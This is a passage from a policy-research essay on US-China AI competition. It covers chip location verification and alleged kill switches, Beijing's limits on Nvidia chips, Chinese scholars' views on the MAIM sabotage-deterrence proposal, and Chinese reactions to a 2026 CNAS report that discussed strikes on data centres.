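This kind of tracking does not need a satellite signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one popular method, in which a server at a known place messages the chip, the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from a chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If a chip licensed for Malaysia answers a nearby server too slowly, it may have moved, or it may just have a poor connection. The method shows roughly where a chip is but cannot stop it working.

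When the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia, it cited the lawmakers' calls for tracking. It also said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked the company to explain itself and submit evidence. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities". The next day, People's Daily asked in a commentary how anyone could trust Nvidia. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that Nvidia answered that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them too.

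The regulator was right that American lawmakers wanted tracking, and later events largely supported its claim that the technology existed. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that helps customers monitor their chips and can show which country the chips are in. In 2026 Foster said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet the bill's requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026). The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, had publicly called those requirements untested and potentially unworkable.

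Diario Libre's *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre la ubicación de sus chips* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for foreign companies that rent out its chips. The software runs on the customer's server and sends data to a platform that Nvidia manages. The Taiwanese article *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, from 聯合新聞網, stresses that the software is neither a built-in GPS locator nor a remote switch.

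The evidence for a shut-off is much weaker. The Cyberspace Administration does not appear to have published any proof that the H20 had one. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American group that supports the bill, quotes a clause saying the bill must not be read as requiring features "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Congress could still require such features later. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill left more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, to a feasibility study. Foster now plans a stricter bill under which an advanced chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. Such a chip could be stopped by withholding permission, so his bill would create much of what the Chinese regulator had alleged.

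CSIS warned that such mandates, even if never misused, could erode the trust on which American chip sales depend. The H200's route made things worse. The American government had the chips sent through the United States so that it could legally take its cut, and Beijing reportedly worried that hidden vulnerabilities might be added to the chips along the way.

Beijing first responded to the possibility that an adversary could disable its AI chips by demanding an explanation and publicising its suspicions. It steered government users away from the chips before private users, and barred the chips from state-funded data centres. Private companies had to apply to buy a limited number. Chinese chipmakers gained customers at every stage, but Beijing did not ban the chips everywhere, as it might have done if it had been sure of the threat.

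Rationing American chips also makes more sense as a defense against a shut-off than against spying. If a fifth of a country's AI computing depends on chips that a rival can switch off, lowering that share reduces what the country could lose. A ration does less against spying, because one compromised chip in a sensitive network may be enough. Keeping American chips out of government work would guard against that. Officials may have had both dangers in mind, but the two measures would also protect Huawei's sales, and that may have been the aim instead.

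Washington soon cut off Chinese companies' computing power without using a hidden switch. After the November rule on overseas data centres, the developer Z.ai fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI, another developer, warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Both cases come from Reuters reporting in the Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Chinese officials who had warned against depending on American chips could cite these cases, whether or not they had been right about the H20.

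### Four explanations for the refusals

Analysts could explain Beijing's reluctance in four ways, and each implies something different about what should have happened next.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Self-reliance advocates had gained lasting influence | Limits survive a better American offer and a shortage of chips, and officials tie imports to domestic purchases |
| Officials were confident in Chinese chips | They refuse chips that Chinese products can match and admit better ones |
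| Beijing was bargaining | It names a price, or relents when Washington makes a concession |
| Officials feared tampering | They are strictest with sensitive users and object to the route through the United States |

Confidence in Chinese chips explains the refusals of 2025 fairly well. The Financial Times reported that September that regulators had asked Huawei, Cambricon and others to compare their products with the chips Nvidia made for China, and had concluded that the Chinese ones were about as good or better. That would be a good reason to refuse the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, but the H200 was considerably more powerful. By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are weaker than the H200, for over $35 billion. These customers evidently either disagreed with the regulators or could not get enough Chinese chips.

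Supply was the bigger problem. The sources in the Straits Times' report on the companies' 2027 budgets say that Chinese factories cannot keep pace with demand. SMIC has had limited room to expand, and TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers under the new American rules. Officials might still have been confident that Chinese chips would catch up if the home market was protected, but self-reliance advocates believe the same thing, so the second explanation would then be part of the first.

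The order of events gives some support to the view that Beijing was bargaining. Beijing discouraged the H20 in August 2025, and four months later Washington offered a better chip. But Beijing did not accept that chip in quantity, and it is not known to have stated terms for doing so. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump said in November 2026 that Washington might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, but only once the chips were no longer the most advanced.

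Beijing also had a better way to put pressure on Washington, which was to restrict rare earths. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* describes Xi's hospitality to Trump at their November summit as a way to stop further controls. An economist quoted there said Beijing needed to hold off on reimposing its curbs on rare earths because that would wreck the truce, though the Chinese commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that same week. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. Refusing Nvidia's products puts less pressure on Washington and hurts Chinese companies more, so it would be a strange first choice.

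Beijing's fear of tampering was probably genuine, at least for government use, since it was strictest there and complained specifically about the chips' detour through the United States. But officials let ByteDance and Tencent install chips that had made the same detour. In August 2025 a social media account linked to the state broadcaster called the H20 neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe. Someone who believed that a rival could switch the chip off would have little reason to mention its electricity use. The security concern was also convenient for people who opposed the chip on other grounds.

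The record best fits the view that advocates of self-reliance had lasting influence. Beijing's restrictions stayed in place after the US ban that might have justified them ended, and after a much better chip became available. They continued even when domestic factories could not meet demand and companies were paying three times as much for servers. Yet the state let in some H200s when the shortage became severe, and it reversed its position twice between January and July 2026. The advocates seem to have made domestic chips the default, so that a company that wants a foreign chip must now justify it, but they could not prevent every exception.

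### Whether the political effect reverses

Easing the controls did not restore the market Nvidia had before them, partly because each concession was short-lived. Beijing summoned Nvidia only about two weeks after Washington released the H20, and Lutnick's explanation had made the sale look like a trap. Washington kept adding other controls while it allowed H200 sales. A Chinese manager deciding what to buy for the next five years had little reason to treat either offer as a lasting change. No one has tried a durable concession, so these episodes show only how Beijing responds to concessions that look temporary and come with an openly stated wish to keep China dependent.

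Chinese companies have responded faster to tightening than to loosening. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. After the November rule, it considered moving as much as half of its Nvidia budget for chips, rented computing and related hardware to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, according to the same Reuters report. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. None of the three has settled on an amount, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Tencent expects to spend less overall in 2027 than in 2026, and its president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

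Beijing's continued refusal of American chips also does not prove that American pressure created the preference for Chinese ones. The shock of the ZTE and Huawei bans could have changed officials' minds for good, or, as Allen argues, Beijing could have wanted to do without American technology all along. In both cases, it would have kept refusing after the controls were eased. The H20 and H200 episodes rule out only the view that self-reliance advocates need fresh pressure each year to keep their influence.

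Cai's account leaves more room for the effect to weaken. Cai argues that American pressure can force progress in China, but not automatically, and that wasteful duplication or low-grade substitutes might entrench the gap instead. If that happened while Nvidia's chips were still on offer, companies such as Tencent would have a stronger case for importing them. The July 2026 permission shows that officials will listen to that case when the shortage is bad enough. But by December, Congress was preparing to make the best chips unavailable for at least another 18 months, and Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200.

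## Chinese scholars on deterring AI projects by threatened sabotage

Export controls deny a rival the chips for a large AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicted that if a rival went ahead with one anyway, other countries would sabotage it. It proposed turning that expectation into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data.

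### How MAIM would work

The argument starts from superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government has reason to fear a rival getting close to it, because the rival may gain an irreversible advantage if it keeps control of the system, and the system may endanger everyone if it doesn't. Sabotage would prevent both outcomes, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start building such a system.

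The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened, while a MAIM attack stops a project before it finishes. The target loses a data centre or a training run rather than its cities, so the threat is milder, but a government might be more willing to carry it out.

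Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation:

- Espionage. A state spies on rival projects to learn how far they have got.
- Covert sabotage. Insiders tamper with models or chip factories, or hackers quietly spoil a training run.
- Open cyberattack. Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
- Physical attack. Missiles or other weapons hit the data centre. The three authors think this is probably unnecessary.
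- Wider hostilities. The state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

They also propose measures to keep the lower steps of the escalation ladder from leading to war. Governments would explain the ladder to each other, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of something bigger. They would improve their cyberattacks so that they need not use missiles, and put large data centres in remote places, as they once did with missile silos. They would also distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial AI, using inspections that check for the dangerous ones without exposing trade secrets.

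American projects are targets too. Snider (2024) reported in *The New Cold War* that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, before China does. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that kind of project because rivals would not passively accept the result. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that both Xi and Vladimir Putin would act if an American monopoly were imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeated in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their September reply to critics, that no superpower would stay passive.

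MAIM therefore depends on what people in Beijing believe. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, breaks the argument into three claims and reviews the Western objections to each. The first is about what China would expect to happen to it if the United States built superintelligence first. Chinese scholars are better placed than American ones to say whether that claim is right and how a threat of sabotage looks to China.

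### How much Chinese writing there is

Six web searches, five in Chinese, found no Chinese text that mentions MAIM by name. They did find writing on related subjects: four articles in Chinese academic journals, a Tsinghua University report, an interview on the news site Guancha.cn and two essays in English. All of it predates September 2026, when Americans began to talk publicly about strikes on Chinese data centres.

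The searches did not cover China's journal databases, so an article on MAIM may well exist there. Academic publishing is also slow, and the Chinese military and security services do not post their planning on the open web. The lack of discussion in the search results is fair evidence that MAIM has not become a common topic in freely available Chinese writing, but it does not show whether officials have studied the proposal.

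The sample also leans towards the side of the domestic debate that favours cooperation abroad. Most of the writers are scholars of international relations, and several have spent years in dialogues with American counterparts. Such people are more likely to favour cooperation than engineers or industrial planners are. If a threat of sabotage were strengthening techno-nationalists, the evidence would appear in other publications first.

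### The case against the nuclear analogy

The fullest Chinese argument that bears on MAIM is in Su Ruolin and Jia Kai's *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the Nuclear Analogy Trap"), published in the third 2025 issue of International Politics Studies, a Peking University journal. Su and Jia, who both teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, don't discuss MAIM or deterrence by sabotage. They had time to notice the proposal, since one of their footnotes cites a web page they consulted on 30 April 2025, eight weeks after the MAIM paper came out.

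The scholars were arguing with people who want to govern AI the way the world governs nuclear technology. They name, among others, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, who wants limits on the spread of the most advanced AI, and Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who urged leaders in 2023 to learn from nuclear arms control. That year the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also called for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

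Su and Jia say such comparisons go wrong in two ways. They call one the disruptive-technology fallacy, in which people compare AI to nuclear weapons because each stood out from the other technologies of its day, though that doesn't make the two alike. Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a limited set of uses, whereas AI depends heavily on open-source work and has uses that nobody can list in advance. In this respect, they write, AI is more like solar power.

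The risks differ too. Nuclear regulators know what the danger is, even if they don't know exactly where it lies. With AI, neither regulators nor developers can predict the danger, which Su and Jia call "common ignorance". Governments that treat AI as a second atom bomb will push research into secrecy. They may also put so much money into AI that they miss the next important technology.

Su and Jia also criticize the Cold War fallacy, which treats US-China competition over AI like the US-Soviet rivalry. Washington and Moscow led separate blocs with almost no economic ties, whereas the United States and China depend on each other's supply chains in a world with many other powers. The two superpowers could also limit the spread of nuclear weapons by watching scarce materials and large facilities, while AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, which are harder to police. Su and Jia's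 main example of the mistake is the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. They argue that a country under a technology blockade will replace foreign technology with its own more quickly, so the policy works against its own aim. They cite DeepSeek as a typical case, but add that it does not necessarily mean China has broken through the blockade.

Su and Jia also think that talk of non-proliferation could start an AI race. Governments remember that the nuclear treaty restricted countries that had not yet tested a weapon, and may hurry to develop AI before similar rules arrive. Su and Jia blame the Cold War comparison partly on muddled thinking, but they also write that American hawks promote it to win support at home for a hard line on China.

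Two parts of Su and Jia's argument also count against MAIM. They cite research suggesting that national power depends on how widely a technology spreads as well as on who has it first, and note that electricity took 50 years to raise productivity. If advanced AI spread that slowly, a rival's lead would not be an emergency, and nobody would need to attack a data centre to prevent it. They also say that nuclear rivals had clear limits, while AI has no agreed "bottom line". MAIM needs one, because a government has to know which project would provoke an attack.

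Their claim that AI is too dispersed to control is weaker against MAIM, which depends on chips and computing power being scarce. Anyone can copy a published model, but training a leading one takes a lot of computing power in large facilities. At that stage, a uranium enrichment plant is a better comparison than a solar panel. Su and Jia themselves note that large language models turned computing power into a bottleneck. Fudan professor Cai Cuihong said in her August 2026 interview with Guancha.cn that models' capabilities spread easily while chips and computing power remain scarce and strategic.

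### American AI projects as containment

None of the Chinese writers in this group discusses MAIM, but several see America's AI projects and policies as containment. Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang (2025), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, studied Stargate for China's science ministry in *美国"星际之门项目"对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示*. Stargate is a private venture to build data centres, which OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025. Li and Yang describe it as a combination of government, companies and research institutes that aims to speed up AGI and consolidate American technological hegemony.

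Li and Yang expect it to bring a tighter technology blockade, fiercer competition in foreign markets and a struggle over AI specialists. They first recommend breaking through bottlenecks in core technology and spending more on research. They also recommend attracting experts from abroad and widening international cooperation, so even here the advice goes beyond self-reliance. The danger they describe is falling behind, and their summary of the problem does not mention sabotage.

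Their reading of Stargate raises a difficulty for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI. Governments will find it hard to agree on that distinction if researchers working for a Chinese ministry see a company's building programme as a state drive for hegemony. An American official could make the same mistake about a Chinese company.

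Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, similarly groups American policies together in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Xiao lists wider investment screening, export controls, the Entity List and the official aim of "winning the AI race", and says Washington justified them all "in the name of safeguarding national security".

In her interview, Cai described three stages of US policy. The first Trump administration restricted particular companies and transactions. The Biden administration targeted everything that determines how good China's AI can get, from chip design and memory to model training. The second Trump administration added a contest over whose AI the rest of the world would use. On this account, a threat to wreck training runs would be a more violent way to pursue an aim the US already had under Biden.

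Cai's forecast of the Chinese response is less inward-looking than the word "self-reliance" suggests. The interviewer asked about reports that Washington might restrict or ban Chinese models after the release of Kimi K3, which Cai thought had narrowed the gap with the best American models. She answered that Washington's greatest fear is that the contest will shift to a worldwide ecosystem of open-source models. This response would also make sabotage less useful, because copies of a published model would survive an attack on the data centre that trained it, though an attack could still stop the next model.

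### Hotlines and the risk of misreading a failure

Interest in mutual restraint is the easiest position to find. In May 2026 Xi and Trump met in Beijing and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The next month Tsinghua's center published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The center has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019, and it does research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. It also issued the report in Chinese, as *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), so the arguments were meant for Chinese readers too.

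In her essay for the report, Xiao warns that governments may mistake system failures for hostile acts. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, officials may struggle to tell the two apart, and that uncertainty could itself be dangerous in a crisis. She does not connect this to MAIM, but it may be the best objection to MAIM in the Chinese material. Covert sabotage is meant to look like a fault, so a government that knows its rival has adopted the tactic has reason to suspect an attack whenever a training run fails. It may retaliate for a software bug, or dismiss a real attack as a bug and draw no lesson from it.

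Qi Haotian, of Peking University, proposes a hotline as a partial remedy. It would be used only to establish whether an AI incident is real, how far it has spread and whether someone has faked it. Each side would send the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident it is about who was responsible, any signs of deception and what it has done to contain the damage. Deciding whom to blame would come later. The hotline would be useful if both governments wanted to rule out an accident. But a government that had sabotaged the other's AI project would have a strong reason to lie, and Qi does not say how the other side could tell.

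He is also pessimistic about goodwill. In an ordinary security dilemma, each side arms only because it fears the other. He argues that the military AI race is worse because both countries also hope that new technology will change the balance in their favour. Either country could win the race and still end up less secure.

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua center, expects little progress on the most sensitive military questions, where neither side trusts the other or can easily verify its claims. He would start from the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, and later extend it to other strategic systems. An earlier article, *特朗普2.0时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue, Pacific Journal, October 2025), recommended joint work on AI risks and an emphasis on crisis management in security matters.

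Cai Cuihong's proposals come closest to a rule against the acts that MAIM describes. She suggested that the two countries discuss not using AI to attack hospitals, power grids, nuclear facilities and other critical civilian infrastructure. MAIM's open cyberattacks include attacks on the power supply of data centres, so such a rule would forbid some of them, at least where AI carried them out. She did not say whether data centres count as critical civilian infrastructure. This would be the most important question to settle, and each government would be tempted to include its own data centres but not its rival's.

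She viewed deterrence more favourably a few years earlier. Cai's *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, an essay from about 2019, calls mutual deterrence the core of strategic stability and says that advanced AI could deter threats as nuclear weapons did in the Cold War. It also argues that strong countries should prefer defence to attack, because they rely more on advanced networks and have more to lose. In an exchange of sabotage, the United States would have more to lose, because it has far more AI computing power than China. If Chinese strategists reason like this, they may find MAIM less one-sided than the chip controls, which only the United States could impose.

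A later journal article, Cai's *超越"修昔底德陷阱"？*, discusses the "Thucydides trap", the theory that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war. Cai argues that linked supply chains, shared risks and international research communities hold the United States and China back from outright confrontation, and she calls the result "symbiotic competition". But export controls and China's drive to replace foreign parts both cut those supply chains. The more they succeed, the less reliable this restraint becomes, and the more each side would have to depend on threats.

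Some of these scholars accept nuclear comparisons. Qi points to the hotline and arms agreements between Washington and Moscow as a model. Dong Ting, another contributor to the Tsinghua report, notes that one message from Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode, and that the two governments set up a direct line the following year. Su and Jia object to the nuclear comparison when it leads to limits on who may have a technology, which would hurt China, while the Tsinghua contributors accept it when it leads to better communication, which carries no such harm. Su and Jia themselves note that people choose historical comparisons to support the policies they already want.

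### How far Beijing is pursuing AGI

MAIM assumes that governments are racing, or soon will be, towards a decisive form of AI. If Beijing does not see AI that way, Chinese scholars may have ignored the proposal because it describes a race they do not think China has entered. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, supports this view in his essay for the Tsinghua report, writing that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI.

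Lu argues that the United States follows a "model-centric" path, in which a few large companies push their models' capabilities as far as possible, with AGI as the ultimate goal. China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure" path, in which the state builds computing networks, opens factories and public services to AI, and lets capability accumulate across the economy. He thinks the American path is better at producing breakthroughs but could commit the country to the wrong technology. He considers China's path steadier but harder to coordinate, and its breakthroughs harder to predict.

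His claim about the documents is hard to check with a word search because the Chinese phrase for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI of the kind that already exists. Su and Jia use it for the technology of today's large language models, while Li and Yang write "AGI" beside it. Trivium China's analysis of the March 2026 five-year plan lists AGI among the plan's subjects. An American reader may therefore see a declaration of a race to AGI in a Chinese official's promise to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng*, even though the official may mean a better chatbot.

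Lu also calls AGI a strategic asset that needs long-term, high-risk investment, and wants the state to coordinate it. Cai rejects the idea that America cares about the frontier and China about applications. Putting a high value on applications, she told Guancha.cn, "does not mean abandoning frontier innovation". She sees the two countries' approaches converging, with China strengthening its leading models, basic research and chips while the United States catches up on power grids and industrial uses. She also cites Stanford University's figure that private AI investment in the United States in 2025 was about 23 times China's, though it leaves out Chinese state money. A country that spends less may talk more about applications because it cannot yet afford to lead at the frontier.

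The scholars' writing supports the limited conclusion that Beijing wants advanced AI but does not describe it as a race with a single finish line. Official descriptions also give an incomplete picture of what Chinese companies are doing. Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres held back, were trying to build the best models they could. An American looking for evidence of a Chinese bid for dominance could point to them.

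Lu's infrastructure path would also make Chinese AI projects harder to sabotage without causing wider harm. If Chinese developers trained their largest models on the national computing network in the five-year plan, the same machines might also serve factories, hospitals and local governments, and an attack on the training run would harm those users too. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep large data centres away from cities to limit the harm from a strike, but that wouldn't protect people elsewhere who rely on the data centres' services.

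## Chinese reactions to the September 2026 talk of strikes on data centres

Hendrycks and colleagues thought sabotage would probably stop a rival's AI project without missiles. On 27 August 2026 Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, published a report that discussed missiles as an option against China, and a week later he talked about it at a public event. Chinese news sites and commentators replied within days. Their replies are more direct evidence than the scholars' writing, because they concern attacks on Chinese AI projects rather than a related subject.

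### What Stokes wrote and what he said

Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific programme. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he assumes, rather than forecasts, that AGI is close or already here, and asks how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China.

Much of his answer is cautious. He writes that AGI alone would not bring dominance, since a government would still have to turn it into wealth or military power at a bearable cost. He says AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but "is not the North Star" for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley. He also accepts that nobody may be able to observe the moment when AGI emerges. A government that can't tell how close its rival is to AGI has no good way to decide when to attack.

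Three of his nine recommendations to American policymakers bear on stopping a Chinese project or talking to Beijing about one:

- hold an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI;
- prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first;
- open diplomatic channels with allies and with China, and put AGI on the agenda.

None of the nine mentions bombing, which Stokes discusses elsewhere in the report as the last of several options. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him on the earlier ones, sabotage by infiltrators or hackers. He thought cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" because, according to the Bulgarian site Dir.bg, he believed states already half accept them as normal conduct short of war. Missiles and bombs "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation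 risk". But he did not present them as impractical, and Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes him saying that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". Dir.bg also reports his warning that bombing would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed.

The sentence about sabotage that TechRadar quotes from Stokes refers to "the leading state's AGI systems", which could equally describe an American project attacked by China. This suggests that Stokes was partly describing what any government might do if it fell behind, though TechRadar presented the sentence as advice to Washington.

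His remarks at the online event on 3 September were blunter. He said the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. That comes closer to preparing a strike than an exercise does, since an exercise can end in a decision to do nothing. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, led with the talk of strikes, and most other coverage followed it.

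### Four Chinese replies

Guancha.cn, the news site that had interviewed Cai Cuihong the month before, published its story at 7:41 on the morning of 4 September, when it was still the evening of the event in Washington. The headline called the proposal "extremely reckless". The phrase came from William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington. He had told the Hong Kong newspaper that attacking data centres over what they might later be used for would be the height of recklessness and could start a war between two nuclear powers.

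Guancha.cn added little anger of its own. It said that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but that discussing strikes so openly "poisons the atmosphere". It restated China's official line that military uses of AI must stay under human control and that nobody should turn technology into a contest between blocs. It ended by accusing some American politicians and think-tank staff of habitually threatening strikes and spying.

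That evening Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times who is now a commentator with no official post, posted a much harsher reply on Weibo. According to a long account on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, he called Stokes a typical mainstream scholar from the revolving door between government and think tanks, and said he represented a circle that would do anything to preserve American hegemony. Hu wrote that nobody could rule out a US strike on a Chinese data centre if Washington ever concluded that it could carry one out without a military response.

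He therefore wanted China to treat such an attack as a declaration of war and to strike first at American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, then at targets in the United States itself. He suggested using an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead, which he said would cost no more than a few hundred million yuan, a price "we can completely afford". He also called on China to get more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as quickly as possible, sooner than the Pentagon's forecast of 2030.

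Hu said he did not want a war, and argued that the firmer China's attitude and the better its preparations, the more likely the two countries would be to avoid one. This is ordinary deterrence, with the same logic as MAIM but at a far higher level of violence. A conventional warhead on a long-range missile would also be a dangerous signal, because American officers watching it approach could not tell whether it was nuclear.

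Hu had called for a larger arsenal many times before, so Stokes only gave him an occasion to repeat the demand.

On 5 September the Shanghai outlet Kankan News reported the views of Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Peng said that the Americans were trying to contain AGI as if it were a nuclear weapon, but that the two were completely different. He said AGI would be the base for almost all future technology, much as the internet is now, and that nobody calls the internet a weapon. Su and Jia had made a similar argument in their journal article a year earlier, using solar power as the comparison.

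Peng's comparison is less reassuring than he may have intended, because a government that expects to come second has more to fear if AGI will underlie almost all future technology. Stokes's own doubts about whether AGI would bring dominance are a better answer to the people who want to bomb data centres.

Peng also said the episode showed that the United States had become impatient in its AI race with China. Kankan News made this point in its headline and hashtag, attributing the strike talk to America being rattled. Admirers of the Mate 60 had likewise taken American pressure as a compliment to Chinese progress.

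The Global Times also published a commentary in English, so at least partly for foreign readers. It called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed how close CNAS is to power. Kurt Campbell, one of the think tank's founders, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and the newspaper feared that people like him might bring extreme ideas back into government. On the threat itself, the commentary said only that "China will not let this fantasy succeed", without explaining how.

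The commentary is the only one of the four to explicitly link the talk of strikes to earlier American pressure on Chinese technology. It described containment as having slipped "from a contest over rules into fantasies of force", and the CNAS report as a preview of how far such pressure might go. It called open international cooperation on AI urgent, rather than demanding that China build everything itself, and warned that the world's digital order would collapse once governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat.

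### What the Chinese accounts left out

Neither Guancha.cn nor the Global Times mentioned that Stokes had recommended diplomatic channels with China. Guancha.cn listed "diplomatic" measures among his options for stopping Chinese AGI, but a reader would have taken that to mean diplomatic pressure. Its headline said that the think tank "proposes" attacking data centres, whereas the written recommendation was to hold an exercise. A Chinese reader may find the difference small, because an exercise on when and how to intervene assumes that intervention is a possibility, and Stokes had asked agencies to think about the evidence for it.

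The two outlets also left out Stokes's conclusion that Chinese developers do not pursue AGI as single-mindedly as American ones. Lu Chuanying made a similar point to Chinese readers in the Tsinghua report. Quoting Stokes on this would have let the Global Times say that even a Washington hawk doubted the danger. Its writers either worked from news coverage of the event or found a wholly hostile report more useful.

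The Global Times also misread a remark by Stokes, who had recalled how an earlier generation of officials learned about nuclear weapons and then worked "backwards from the science to the policy implications". The newspaper took this as an admission that he had aimed at "policy impact" from the start. The translation may have caused the error. Guancha.cn and Kankan News both translated "policy implications" as *zhengce yingxiang*, which can mean the implications of a policy question or influence over policy.

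The newspaper also wrote of a "preemptive strike", whereas Guancha.cn had used the Chinese term for a preventive strike. In military language, a pre-emptive strike responds to an attack that seems imminent, while a preventive strike removes a danger that may never arrive. Preventive strikes are much harder to justify legally, so the newspaper's wording made Stokes's idea sound slightly more respectable.

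Like the mainland Chinese stories, TechRadar and Azernews left out the recommended diplomatic channels. The fullest Chinese-language account appeared on the Taiwanese site Yam News on 6 September. It covered the strikes alongside the other recommendations, reported Stokes's uncertainty about when AGI would arrive, and noted that Washington and Beijing were then preparing talks on AI safety. The mainland stories gave a simpler picture, in which an influential American wanted to bomb China and nobody in Washington wanted talks.

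### What the replies asked for

The table records whether each reply called for retaliation, more weapons, hardening of data centres, faster AI work or cooperation.

| Reply | Retaliation | Arms | Hardening | Faster AI work | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guancha.cn, 4 September | no | no | no | no | indirectly |
| Hu Xijin, 4 September | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Peng Jiahao, 5 September | no | no | no | no | no |
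| Global Times, early September | hinted | no | no | no | yes |

Two of these codes are judgement calls. Guancha.cn defended rules that only make sense if several countries keep them, but it did not propose any joint work. The Global Times' promise that the fantasy would not succeed could be a threat or a show of confidence.

None of the four called for buried data centres, better-guarded power supplies or stricter checks on staff, the obvious defences against the attacks Stokes described. Nor did any of them say that China should speed up its AI work or buy only Chinese chips. Only Hu used the threat to argue for more spending, and he wanted it spent on warheads. If the strike talk helped anyone in these first days, it helped people who want a larger nuclear arsenal, and they are not the same people as the advocates of self-reliance.

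This is a small sample, and three of the four replies appeared within two days of the event, when commentators would naturally think first about the bombing itself. Officials would have good reason to keep quiet about any plans to protect data centres, and engineers discuss such things in places that journalists don't read. Beijing had also pushed state-funded data centres to use domestic chips the year before, so commentators had less need to call for it.

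None of the four dealt separately with covert sabotage. Guancha.cn listed espionage and cyber operations among Stokes's options and condemned the threat of spying, but did not say how China should respond. Hu's conditions for war, as 聯合新聞網 reports them, concern a military attack, and a spoiled training run would not obviously meet them. MAIM relies mainly on the lower rungs of its escalation ladder, and Stokes had guessed that a cyberattack might go without serious retaliation. The Chinese replies are not evidence for or against his guess. But one widely read commentator regards a bombed data centre as a reason to attack the United States itself, which makes the higher rungs look even more dangerous than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged.

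### What officials said

Chinese foreign ministry spokespeople took questions about AI several times that autumn, but journalists asked about the planned talks and American trade policy. On 7 September Agence France-Presse asked whether a dialogue would take place within weeks, and the spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides were keeping in touch about AI, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would meet, and Mao referred the reporter to the responsible department, Wallstreetcn reports.

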